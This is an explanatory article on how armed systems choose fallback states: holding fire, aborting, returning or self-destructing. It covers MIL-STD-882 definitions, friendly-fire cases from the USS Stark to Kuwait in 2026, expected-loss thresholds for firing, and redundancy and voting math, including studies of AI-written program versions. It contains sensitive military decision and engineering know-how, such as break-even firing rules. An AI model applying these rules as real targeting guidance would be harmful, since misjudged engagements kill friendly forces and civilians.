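# Safe states for weapons: what a combat system should do when holding fire, aborting or returning may be unsafe

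## What is a safe state, and why does a weapon lack one that always works?

A safe state is a condition in which a machine poses acceptably little danger. Engineers usually choose one in advance, so that the machine can enter it when a part breaks or an operator loses contact. Many machines have an obvious safe state, such as a lift stopped with its brake on or a railway signal showing red. Choosing one for a weapon is harder. A gun that stops firing may leave the soldiers beside it defenseless against whatever it was shooting at. A missile aborted at the last moment still has to come down somewhere, and a drone that turns for home may run into friendly forces on the way.

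The problem has grown as armed forces give weapons more to do without a person at the controls. A pilot with a failing engine can pick a field to land in, but an uncrewed aircraft has only its default behavior, meaning what it does without a new order when a fault, a lost radio link or uncertainty arises. Someone has to specify that behavior in advance, without knowing where the aircraft will be when it is needed. In the US military, this work is part of system safety, a discipline whose main document is the standard MIL-STD-882.

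### Machines that can stop, and one that can't

In system safety, a mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. Ice on a step is a hazard, and breaking an ankle on it is a mishap. The standard calls a hazard "a real or potential condition", according to slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association, so an analyst can list a hazard while the system is still a drawing.

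A fail-safe design is one in which a fault puts the system into a state that its designers chose in advance as harmless, usually by stopping it. IEEE's online reference entry *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signaling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire or a failed relay made a signal show "stop". Such designs make the harmless condition the one that needs no power. In a lift, for example, springs clamp the brake shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the lift without a computer having to detect it. Under Los Alamos National Laboratory's engineering standards for valves and instruments, fail-safe equipment must also stay safe after the loss of power, as a railway signal does by staying red until it is repaired.

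Even for these machines, stopping is sometimes dangerous, as when a lift stops between floors in a burning building. But such exceptions are rare enough for designers to treat them separately, and railway engineers can use very short definitions. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Safe state* defines the term as a condition that continues to preserve safety, without specifying where the train is or what it is doing. The International Electrotechnical Commission is more careful about equipment in general. In a note to *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in its online vocabulary Electropedia, it tells engineers to define the safe conditions for each application.

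An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the red signal, because it comes down if its power is cut. Some oil and gas plant has the same problem. The IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, an entry in a drilling contractors' glossary, gives the international definition with three notes that fit an aircraft well. Some safe states are safer than others, and a process may have to pass through several to reach the final one. Some last only while something keeps controlling the process. And a state that is safe in one respect can make a different accident more likely. For example, shutting down an overheating engine protects an aircraft against fire but reduces its thrust. Level flight, a diversion to the nearest airfield and the approach are all temporary safe states, and the aircraft is as safe as a stopped lift only when it is parked.

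For such machines, engineers aim at a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a fault, usually because spare parts take over. IEEE's *Failure state* adds the category of fail-silent design, which stops producing output when it fails so that nothing downstream acts on wrong data. A fail-silent design is not always fail-safe, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A flight computer can safely go silent if it has two backups, but if it is the only one on board, the aircraft will crash.

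### Safe for what, and where?

A weapon shares the aircraft's difficulty, and it is also designed to do harm. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) addresses this by defining a state as safe when its risk is acceptable "for the operational mode and environment". A state here is a condition of the system, such as armed or powered down, and a system can be in only one at a time. A mode is a type of use, such as maintenance, training or transit.

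The guide's example is the state "weapons armed", which is unsafe while people are moving the system or preparing it for deployment, but safe ("except to the enemy") when the system is engaging a target. The weapon's physical condition is the same in both cases.

So safety in this sense is a property of a state in a situation, and an armed drone can't be called safe or unsafe without specifying both. Let R(s, m, e) be the risk that a system poses in state s, mode m and environment e, and let A be the amount of risk that somebody in authority will accept. State s is safe in that situation when R(s, m, e) ≤ A. A lift has one state, stopped with the brake on, that is safe in practically every mode and environment. A weapon may have a safe state for each situation it meets but no single state that is safe in all of them. The Department of Defense acknowledges in a note on changing modes that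 there may be various safe states, depending on whether the system is, for instance, in training, underwater or airborne. In some situations no available state may be safe, and the designer then has to look for the least risky one.

Scharre (2016) comes to a similar view from outside the safety profession. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he argues that the inherent hazard of an autonomous system depends on its task and surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, is far less dangerous on a closed track than on a crowded street. He also defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do while failing before a person manages to correct it, which grows with every second of delay.

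The Pentagon's wording dates back to at least 2007, when the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* used nearly the same sentence and the same example, including the bracketed words about the enemy. That guide covered vehicles meant to be recovered and expressly excluded missiles, rockets and artillery. The 2021 glossary has no such exclusion, so a definition first written for recoverable vehicles now applies more widely.

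That glossary also contains a second, conflicting definition, in which a system in a safe state "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities". Read literally, this rules out "weapons armed" in every mode, and it rules out flying too, since any aircraft can fall on somebody. Only a weapon that is unloaded, switched off and on the ground comes close. An engineer who copied this definition into a contract would be requiring something that no combat system can provide while in use. The relative definition is workable, and the rest of the guide depends on it, but it requires someone to decide what risk is acceptable. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense standard, *System Safety*, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate acceptance authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Whether a state is safe therefore depends partly on an official's decision, whereas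 the safety of the stopped lift seemed to depend only on its brakes.

### One fault in four places

Suppose a fault makes an armed drone's software unreliable at telling targets apart, while the engine, steering and radio still work. The drone has four options. It can continue its mission and fire if it finds a target. It can hold fire, which means locking its weapons and staying where it is, parked or circling. It can return with its weapons locked. Or it can destroy itself.

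| Where the drone is | Continue | Hold fire | Return | Destroy itself | Least bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the runway, ground crew nearby | Takes off with a known fault | Stays parked for inspection | Is already home | Kills the crew | Hold fire |
| Over its own troops, no enemy near | May fire on them | Circles above them with live munitions | Carries the munitions away | Drops wreckage on them | Return |
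| Over a city | May fire on civilians | Circles above the houses | Leaves, after crossing some streets | Drops wreckage on the streets | Return |
| Guarding troops from an incoming attack | May stop the attack, may hit the wrong thing | Lets the attack through | Lets the attack through | Lets the attack through and adds wreckage | Continue |

A drone on the runway can safely stop, like the lift, and only the mission is lost. The Department of Defense recommends the same state when a system powers up, with propulsion off and weapons disabled.

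When an armed aircraft is over its own troops, the danger is fratricide, the killing or wounding of one's own or allied forces with one's own weapons. Holding fire removes most of that danger, but leaves an aircraft that already has one fault circling overhead with explosives. Returning to base is better, provided that the locks work and the people there know that an armed aircraft is coming. The guide lists a drone that loses contact and "returns armed" among its examples of danger to nearby friendly troops.

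Returning is also the best option over the city, but by a smaller margin. If the base is on the far side, flying home means passing over all the buildings in between, so it is better to take the shortest route to open ground. The guide advises operators to set alternative recovery points, before or during the mission, for cases where flying all the way home is a bad idea.

When an attack is incoming, however, holding fire, aborting and returning all let it through. A drone that may misidentify its target is then better than no drone, at least when only the attacker is in front of it. Under the guide, too, an uncrewed system facing hostile fire should put the defense of personnel first, even if that means catastrophic damage to the system.

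Scharre's case for keeping a person in control assumes that halting a weapon is harmless, which is a problem in that last row. Scharre calls a human who has to approve each engagement "a natural fail-safe", because the human can halt a malfunctioning weapon before it does more damage. This is right when the weapon is shooting at the wrong people. But Scharre's definition of damage potential counts what the machine does before someone corrects it, and has no obvious place for what the enemy does while the machine is stopped. He does weigh military utility against damage potential, but for a defensive weapon that utility consists of people who stay alive, and it's odd to leave them out of the assessment of safety.

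Self-destruction is not the best option in any of the four rows, but it can be the right choice for a different fault in a different place. If a drone's engine is failing over open water, with no ship in sight and no chance of reaching land, blowing itself up hurts nobody and leaves no live munition for a fishing crew to find. A deliberate crash can also be the right fallback, and the guide mentions crashing in a safe zone as one course of action that a program can set in advance.

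Filling in these rows at a desk is easier than having the drone's software pick the right one, because the event that calls for a fallback may also remove the information needed to choose. A drone that has lost its position can't tell whether it is over the city or the sea, and if its radio is dead, no operator can inform it. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the drone one default for every situation, but that default will be wrong in some of them. If the default depends on the situation, the drone has to rely on its sensors when there is most reason to doubt them.

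A Department of Defense guide describes a case where a fixed default went wrong. When a steering cable snapped on an uncrewed boat, the boat entered its preset safe state as planned, which meant spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have been better. It also recommends that operators treat any uncrewed system as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state.

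### Whose safety counts

Which action is "least bad" in the table depends on whose deaths are counted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an incoming attack will kill eight soldiers on average if nobody stops it. The drone with the faulty software stops half of such attacks, so firing cuts the expected deaths among the soldiers to four. But there is also one chance in four that its missile hits a nearby house and kills the twenty people inside, which adds five expected deaths. If only the soldiers count, the drone should fire, because four expected deaths are fewer than eight. If the people in the house count equally, firing leads to nine expected deaths, so the drone should hold fire.

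Whether anyone is on board also matters. Turning back protects an aircraft's crew, and a commander might accept that as a reason to leave troops on the ground without cover. With nobody on board, the remaining concerns are the price of the machine and the risk of its capture. This is why the guide can include an instruction for an uncrewed system to sacrifice itself, which no one would build into an aircraft with two people in it.

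Harm to the enemy is the easiest case in the documents. In 2007 the Department of Defense listed victims of computer errors, including the user, friendly forces, third parties and the environment, but not the enemy. It had to leave the enemy out. If killing the people a weapon is aimed at counted against its safety, no weapon could do its job and pass the test, and the safest design would always be one that never fired.

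The 2021 guide's definition of a mishap supports the same conclusion. It covers events that result in *unintentional* death, injury or damage, whoever the victim is. This excludes an intended strike on an enemy position but includes an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It even includes an accidental shot that happens to kill an enemy soldier.

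The Pentagon's definition of a safe state doesn't settle whether to count all civilian deaths. "Third parties" presumably covers civilians, and a missile that hits the wrong house is a mishap on any reading. But the laws of war don't forbid every strike in which a commander expects some civilian deaths, and deaths that somebody foresaw and accepted are hard to call unplanned. One safety analyst could exclude these deaths from the risk calculation because accepting them was the commander's decision, while another could include them because the people are killed either way. The first would have the drone fire by default at any incoming threat, and the second would have it hold fire near houses. Both could cite the Pentagon's definition, since it leaves open how much risk to whom is acceptable.

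## Why can holding fire be as dangerous as firing?

In May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American frigate USS Stark held its fire while an Iraqi jet approached it in the Persian Gulf. The jet attacked, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, in the same waters, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an approaching aircraft that its crew mistook for an Iranian fighter. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died. Holding fire when in doubt would have saved the airliner, but that is close to what the Stark did.

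### Two ships in the Gulf

The United States was not at war with Iraq in 1987. Iraqi pilots regularly flew down the Gulf to attack tankers trading with Iran, but they had left American warships alone. The Stark's crew therefore had some reason to think the jet on their radar was harmless. They twice radioed the pilot to identify himself and got no answer. He then fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles, and both hit. The Stark did not fire, and its Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without an operator's command, was in standby. Iraq called the attack a mistake, which would make it an unintended engagement by Iraq too. The captain's orders had not required him to wait for the first shot, and the Navy relieved him of command.

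After the attack the United States revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf, which set out when a crew may shoot, to stress a captain's duty to defend the ship. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, operating under the revised rules, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew radioed several warnings and got no answer. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a military identification code. The ship's recordings later showed that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian code. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

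To the crews of both ships, an unidentified aircraft seemed to be approaching without answering the radio. The Pentagon has said that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging, but that leaves open how sure a crew should be before it fires.

### How sure is sure enough?

A simple calculation gives a first answer. In air defense, a track is an object that radar is following. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, Lf the loss if the crew shoots a friendly or civilian track, and Le the loss if the crew holds fire and a hostile gets through. Assume for now that every shot hits and every hostile left alone causes the loss Le.

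If the crew fires, it does harm only when the track was not hostile, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × Lf. If the crew holds, it suffers harm only when the track was hostile, so the expected loss is p × Le. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × Lf < p × Le

and solving for p gives the break-even rule: fire only if

p > Lf / (Lf + Le).

Le is 37, the number of deaths on the Stark, except in the last two rows of the table, which assume an attack that sinks the ship and kills 200. Lf is 290, the number of deaths on Flight 655, if the track might be an airliner, and 2 if it might be a friendly jet with a crew of two.

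| If it isn't hostile, the track is | Lf | Le | Fire only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly jet with two aboard | 2 | 37 | 5% |
| An airliner with 290 aboard | 290 | 37 | 89% |
| A friendly jet with two aboard | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| An airliner with 290 aboard | 290 | 200 | 59% |

So the confidence a crew needs before firing depends on what the track might be. It should fire on a possible fighter if there is a 5% chance that the aircraft is hostile, but on a possible airliner only if it is nearly 90% sure.

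In practice a crew doesn't know which of these harmless things the track would be, and a small chance that it is an airliner can make firing the worse choice. Suppose the track has an even chance of being hostile and is otherwise either an airliner or a friendly jet. Holding fire then has an expected loss of 18.5 lives, and firing has a lower expected loss only if the chance of an airliner is below about 6%. At Bandar Abbas, where civilian and military aircraft shared a runway, the chance that a departing aircraft was an airliner was surely much higher.

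### What the rule leaves out

The 5% figure is too low to be a real policy. A ship that fired at every track with a 5% chance of being hostile would shoot down about eighteen friendly jets for each attacker it stopped. It would save 37 sailors and kill about as many aviators, but it would also destroy a good part of an air wing, and the surviving pilots would refuse to fly near the ship. Lf has to include the aircraft, the missions it would have flown and the protection it gave the ship, all of which raise the threshold.

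Interceptors can also miss. If a ship's missile stops only half of attackers but always hits an airliner, which doesn't dodge, firing saves only half as many people. The threshold then rises from 89% to 94% for a possible airliner and from 5% to about 10% for the two-person jet. If the missile is equally likely to miss a friend or a foe, the threshold doesn't change, because misses reduce the lives saved and the lives lost by firing in the same proportion.

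The rule also assumes that a crew must fire or hold now, when it can often wait. Waiting may reveal what the track is, but it leaves less time to stop an attack. Suppose p is one half, and waiting one more minute would identify the track for certain but cut the chance of a successful interception from 100% to 60%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 7.4 lives, because the track is hostile half the time and a hostile track gets through four times in ten. If the track might be an airliner, firing at once has an expected loss of 145 lives, so the crew should wait. If it might be a two-person jet, firing at once has an expected loss of only one life. By this arithmetic the crew should fire before identifying the track, a decision an investigator would be unlikely to accept.

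When civilians may be the victims, the law of armed conflict also doesn't let an attacker offset doubt about a target with the number of lives that firing might save. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and only then may weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. A crew that is only half sure an aircraft is military rather than an airliner can't justify firing by the number of sailors on its ship.

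Finally, the enemy can change p. If it learns that a ship never fires on aircraft in an airline corridor, it can send its attackers along the corridor. Against a ship that fires on anything unidentified, it can send cheap decoys and let the ship waste its missiles or hit its own side. Firing may also start a fight. If the Stark had shot down the Iraqi jet before it attacked, the United States would have had to explain why it had killed a pilot from a country it was not at war with.

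Despite these gaps, the rule explains why holding fire is a good default for some weapons and a bad one for others. The US Army's Patriot is a good example.

### A missile system that fires unless someone stops it

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire by default and shoots only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires by default unless an operator stops it.

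According to Hawley, one of the contractor's engineers said they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing by default made sense for Safeguard because letting a nuclear warhead through would have been a catastrophe and there was almost nothing friendly at that altitude to hit, so the break-even threshold was close to zero. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies for the Army found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

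Ballistic missiles changed that because they arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to shoot at Iraqi Scuds. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley says that the Army came home overconfident, then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He warned about the consequences in a 1992 paper.

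The first shootdown came a few days into the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. A British Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft, was returning to its base in Kuwait. Many uncrewed aircraft also return to base by default. A Patriot battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and so as an attack on the battery. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defense, and they did, killing both men in the Tornado. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) adds that later inquiries found the aircraft's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the battery lacked both training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

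The next day, the pilot of an American F-16 got a cockpit warning that a ground radar was tracking the jet, and fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. It belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The battery that shot down the Tornado had feared this kind of missile. Like that battery's crew, the F-16 pilot had seconds to decide whether a threatening signal came from an enemy, and chose to fire.

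### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers in standby. The computer could still detect and classify tracks in automatic mode, but no missile could be launched until someone returned the launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

The battery's behavior now depended on two settings.

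| | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing fires | Fires if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic mode | Nothing fires | Fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers are in standby, a commander watching the battery can't tell which of the two modes it is in. The difference appears only when the launchers go back to ready.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the air battle from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the software had already classified a track as one. Readying the launchers removed the last barrier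 to firing, and the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that uses its own radar seeker to steer into its target at the end of its flight. When it arrived, there was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. The pilot, who was alone on board, died.

The hold worked as designed while it lasted. It became a hazard when someone lifted it, because the system was still set to fire and had a target. Similarly, if a saw's switch is on when the power fails, the saw can start again when the power returns, perhaps while somebody is clearing the blade. Manufacturers deal with this by fitting switches that drop to "off" when the current stops, so that a person has to restart the machine on purpose. The Patriot batteries had no such safeguard in April 2003. It would have been safer to put the system into semi-automatic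 mode before taking it out of standby, so that readying the launchers and firing them took two separate orders.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then imposed a stricter hold that barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Because a ballistic missile usually arrives before permission can, Hawley judges that the hold in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched no more missiles during the invasion and, "luckily" in Hawley's word, no more ballistic missiles came. The hold was therefore never tested in a situation where it could have led to deaths, so its clean record is weak evidence that it was a good rule. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

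### Who was to blame?

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the officer who gave the order receive a reprimand from a general for failing to terminate the engagement once the missile was in the air. The board thought he had enough evidence at the time to do so.

Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who encouraged them to trust the system. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18, since they had fired at what the computer classified as a ballistic missile.

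That last point doesn't quite answer the board. The officer could have called off the shot because he doubted the missile was there, without knowing that a friendly jet was. But under the break-even rule, doubt alone would not have made that the right choice. If the track had been real, terminating the engagement would have let a ballistic missile through, and he had seconds to judge the odds. Hawley's strongest argument is about the arrangement itself. The standby policy had turned a routine order about equipment into an order to fire, and the officer either hadn't learned that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Reprimanding him for not calling off the shot doesn't change that arrangement.

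Hawley has a stake in this reading because he had predicted trouble in his unpublished 1992 paper. But he reports that a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (the 2003 campaign).

He also counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, so Patriot hit the wrong target in nearly one engagement in five. That error rate would have been easily acceptable for Safeguard but would be intolerable around an airport. Whether it was acceptable for Patriot depends on how much damage the other nine targets would have done, which the count doesn't measure.

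The Army added oversight to the decision to engage and began to teach operators how to question the computer's classifications, though training hardly got any longer. Hawley says that the same kind of error still turned up in tests when events didn't follow the script. He wants to keep the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on approving each shot. But he doubts that people can supervise such a system well. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

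Scharre called a human approving each engagement a natural fail-safe. The F/A-18 case shows a difficulty with this idea, because there was a person between the software and the launch, and that person's order set off the missile.

### The Gettysburg and the broken reply

The Navy shot down one of its own jets on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it misidentified two of the carrier's F/A-18F fighters as threats and fired missiles at them. The two crew of the downed jet survived, and the other jet narrowly escaped.

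The strike group had been in the Red Sea for only a week. It had launched its first strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, only hours before, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, so there were both attackers and jets from the Gettysburg's own carrier in the air that night.

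The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It also found that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shootdown. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy cited too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people who speak up when they think the captain is wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also mentions a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for a possible friendly fire incident.

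The faulty equipment matters most for the break-even rule, because it affects p. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). When an aircraft doesn't answer, a crew should become more suspicious, but how much more depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one track in ten is hostile, that hostile aircraft never answer, and that friendly ones fail to answer 2% of the time. A silent track then has about an 85% chance of being hostile. But if the ship's own receiver is dead, every track is silent, so the chance that a silent track is hostile is still 10%.

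A crew that doesn't know its receiver has failed will act on the 85% figure. Something like this may have happened on the Gettysburg. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, and that reports of failures weren't reaching decision-makers. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage shortly before the incident, while a helicopter landed.

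The investigators' verdict is hard to reconcile with the simple rule. With two people in the jet and a whole crew on the cruiser, the rule's threshold for firing would have been a 5% chance of attack or less, below even the 10% in the example. Either the captain's information, properly read, made an attack even less likely than that, or the Navy holds captains to a much higher standard than counting lives would suggest. The second explanation is more plausible. A cruiser escorting a carrier is partly there to protect the carrier's aircraft, and it can't do that if it fires on every jet it is unsure about. The Navy also considers what the captain should have checked, whereas the rule takes p as given.

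### Kuwait, 2026

The most recent large case is also the least explained. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a campaign against Iran, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. On the morning of 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected and were in stable condition, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

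Official findings go little further than that. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause. Press accounts disagree even about the weapon. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports citing unnamed officials that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. A New Lines Magazine article written three days after the event described a Patriot as more likely and drew a warning about AI from it. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that specialists who had studied images also thought an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. Valduga added that the public record had still not fully explained the misidentification.

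Whether a Patriot or a fighter pilot shot down the jets matters when choosing a default. If it was a Patriot in automatic mode, the incident is like those of 2003. If it was a pilot, a person chose the targets, perhaps by eye, and a default of holding fire until a person approves would not have helped. There is no official cause, so the case supports neither conclusion.

Kuwait's defenders had recent evidence of what a missed attacker could do, because an Iranian drone had hit Port Shuaiba the day before and killed six American soldiers. Radar never detected that drone and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), so this was not a case of holding fire. But a crew that has just heard of such a strike will probably put a higher value on both p and Le, whatever its instruments show.

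Another American jet, this time an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had mistakenly targeted the jet, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces in the area. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

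The Vincennes, the Gettysburg, the Kuwaiti defenders and the American aircraft over Hormuz all made their mistakes during a real attack or soon after one. An attack is a good reason to suspect an unknown track, since a larger share of aircraft are hostile. But it also brings out friendly fighters, which fly fast, change course and return in a hurry, sometimes with damaged radios. A weapon designed to fire more readily during an attack will therefore do so when the most friendly aircraft are within its reach, while one designed to hold fire will do so when the people it protects are most likely to need it.

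## When should a weapon keep working after a fault instead of shutting down?

A ship under missile attack is worse off if its defenses shut down whenever a sensor fails. A fail-operational design keeps the weapon working after a fault. It requires spare equipment and a way to identify the faulty part, because a broken sensor may report a target that isn't there instead of stopping its reports.

### Two channels can stop, three can carry on

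A channel is a chain of equipment that can do the whole job by itself, such as a sensor with its own computer and power supply. A weapon with one channel has nothing to check it against. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't identify which channel is wrong, so the cautious response is to stop. With three, it can use the two that agree and ignore the third.

Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 missions, so p = 0.001, and that the failures have nothing to do with one another. A system that needs two working channels out of three fails when at least two fail on the same mission:

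3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

The first term covers the three ways exactly two channels can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. The result is about 3 failures in a million missions, against 1,000 in a million for a single channel. A pair of channels that stops at any disagreement would stop about 2,000 times in a million missions. Duplicating a channel this way therefore makes a weapon much less likely to act on a false reading, but twice as likely to shut down.

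A vote can follow rules other than majority. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for combining detectors, which are programs that find and label objects in an image. One rule accepts whatever any detector reports, another requires at least half to agree, and the third requires all of them to agree. The table applies these rules to three independent detectors. Each raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 missions without a threat and misses one in 1,000 real threats.

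| The weapon treats a threat as real if | False alarms per million | Misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports it | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| Two of the three report it | 3 | 3 |
| All three report it | 0.001 | 3,000 |

Choosing a voting rule also means choosing whether to fire or hold fire when in doubt. A rule that favors firing would have suited Safeguard, the system against nuclear missiles, but one that favors holding fire would be better near an airport.

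After a fault, a fail-operational weapon has less in reserve. If one of three channels has failed, the other two must both work, and the chance of losing at least one of them over another full mission is about 2 in 1,000. That is twice the risk for a weapon that started with only one channel. The weapon should therefore finish any task it can't safely abandon, then go somewhere it can stop. Engineers call this gradual loss of function graceful degradation. The Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that lost propulsion and could no longer do its mission, but could still steer and tried to glide to a safe point chosen before the flight.

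### What a shared cause does to the numbers

The figure of 3 in a million holds only if the channels fail independently. Real channels often share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a line of code, so one event can disable them all. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. Those failures occur in 0.05 × 0.001 of missions, or 50 in a million. Independent failures add 3 × (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 3 in a million, for a total of about 53 in a million.

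Adding more channels hardly helps. Independent failures would disable a five-channel system that needs three working channels only once in a hundred million missions, but the shared cause would still disable it 50 times in a million. To reduce failures from the shared cause to 3 in a million missions, designers would have to cut the shared portion of channel failures from 5% to 0.3%.

This is easy to miss if one looks only at how much voting helps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes scoring a voting system by its gain as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. The three channels with the shared cause would score 95%, because they remove 947 of the 997 failures per million that voting could have removed. But the system would still fail about 18 times as often as a designer would calculate by assuming independence.

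The Pentagon's guide says programs should minimize common-cause failures that carry high or serious risk. Its examples include a convoy vehicle whose steering has redundant position sensing and control, and a swarm in which each aircraft has its own redundant navigation controls. It also says an uncrewed system needs redundancy against failures that a human operator would have prevented in a crewed one. A pilot is in effect an extra channel that seldom fails for the same reason as the electronics.

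### Three copies of one model

A learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on data, such as a program that recognizes tanks in camera images. Running the same trained model on three computers protects against hardware faults, because if one computer overheats, the other two carry on. But identical copies that receive the same image normally give the same answer, so when the model mistakes a bus for a tank, all three copies make the same mistake. The shared portion of such errors is 100%, so voting does not change the error rate.

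The usual remedy is diversity. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests training models with different designs, or on different data, and combining their outputs with a voter. Software engineers have long tried something similar with hand-written programs, called N-version programming. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

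Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed an entry test. In a million random trials, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected by chance. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged less than one.

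Failures were spread unevenly across the groups. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the rest averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a program working alone. A designer who picks three versions without knowing which bugs they share may get a nearly perfect system, or one in which two programs with the same bug outvote the correct one. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which suggests that clearer requirements would help as much as a fourth program.

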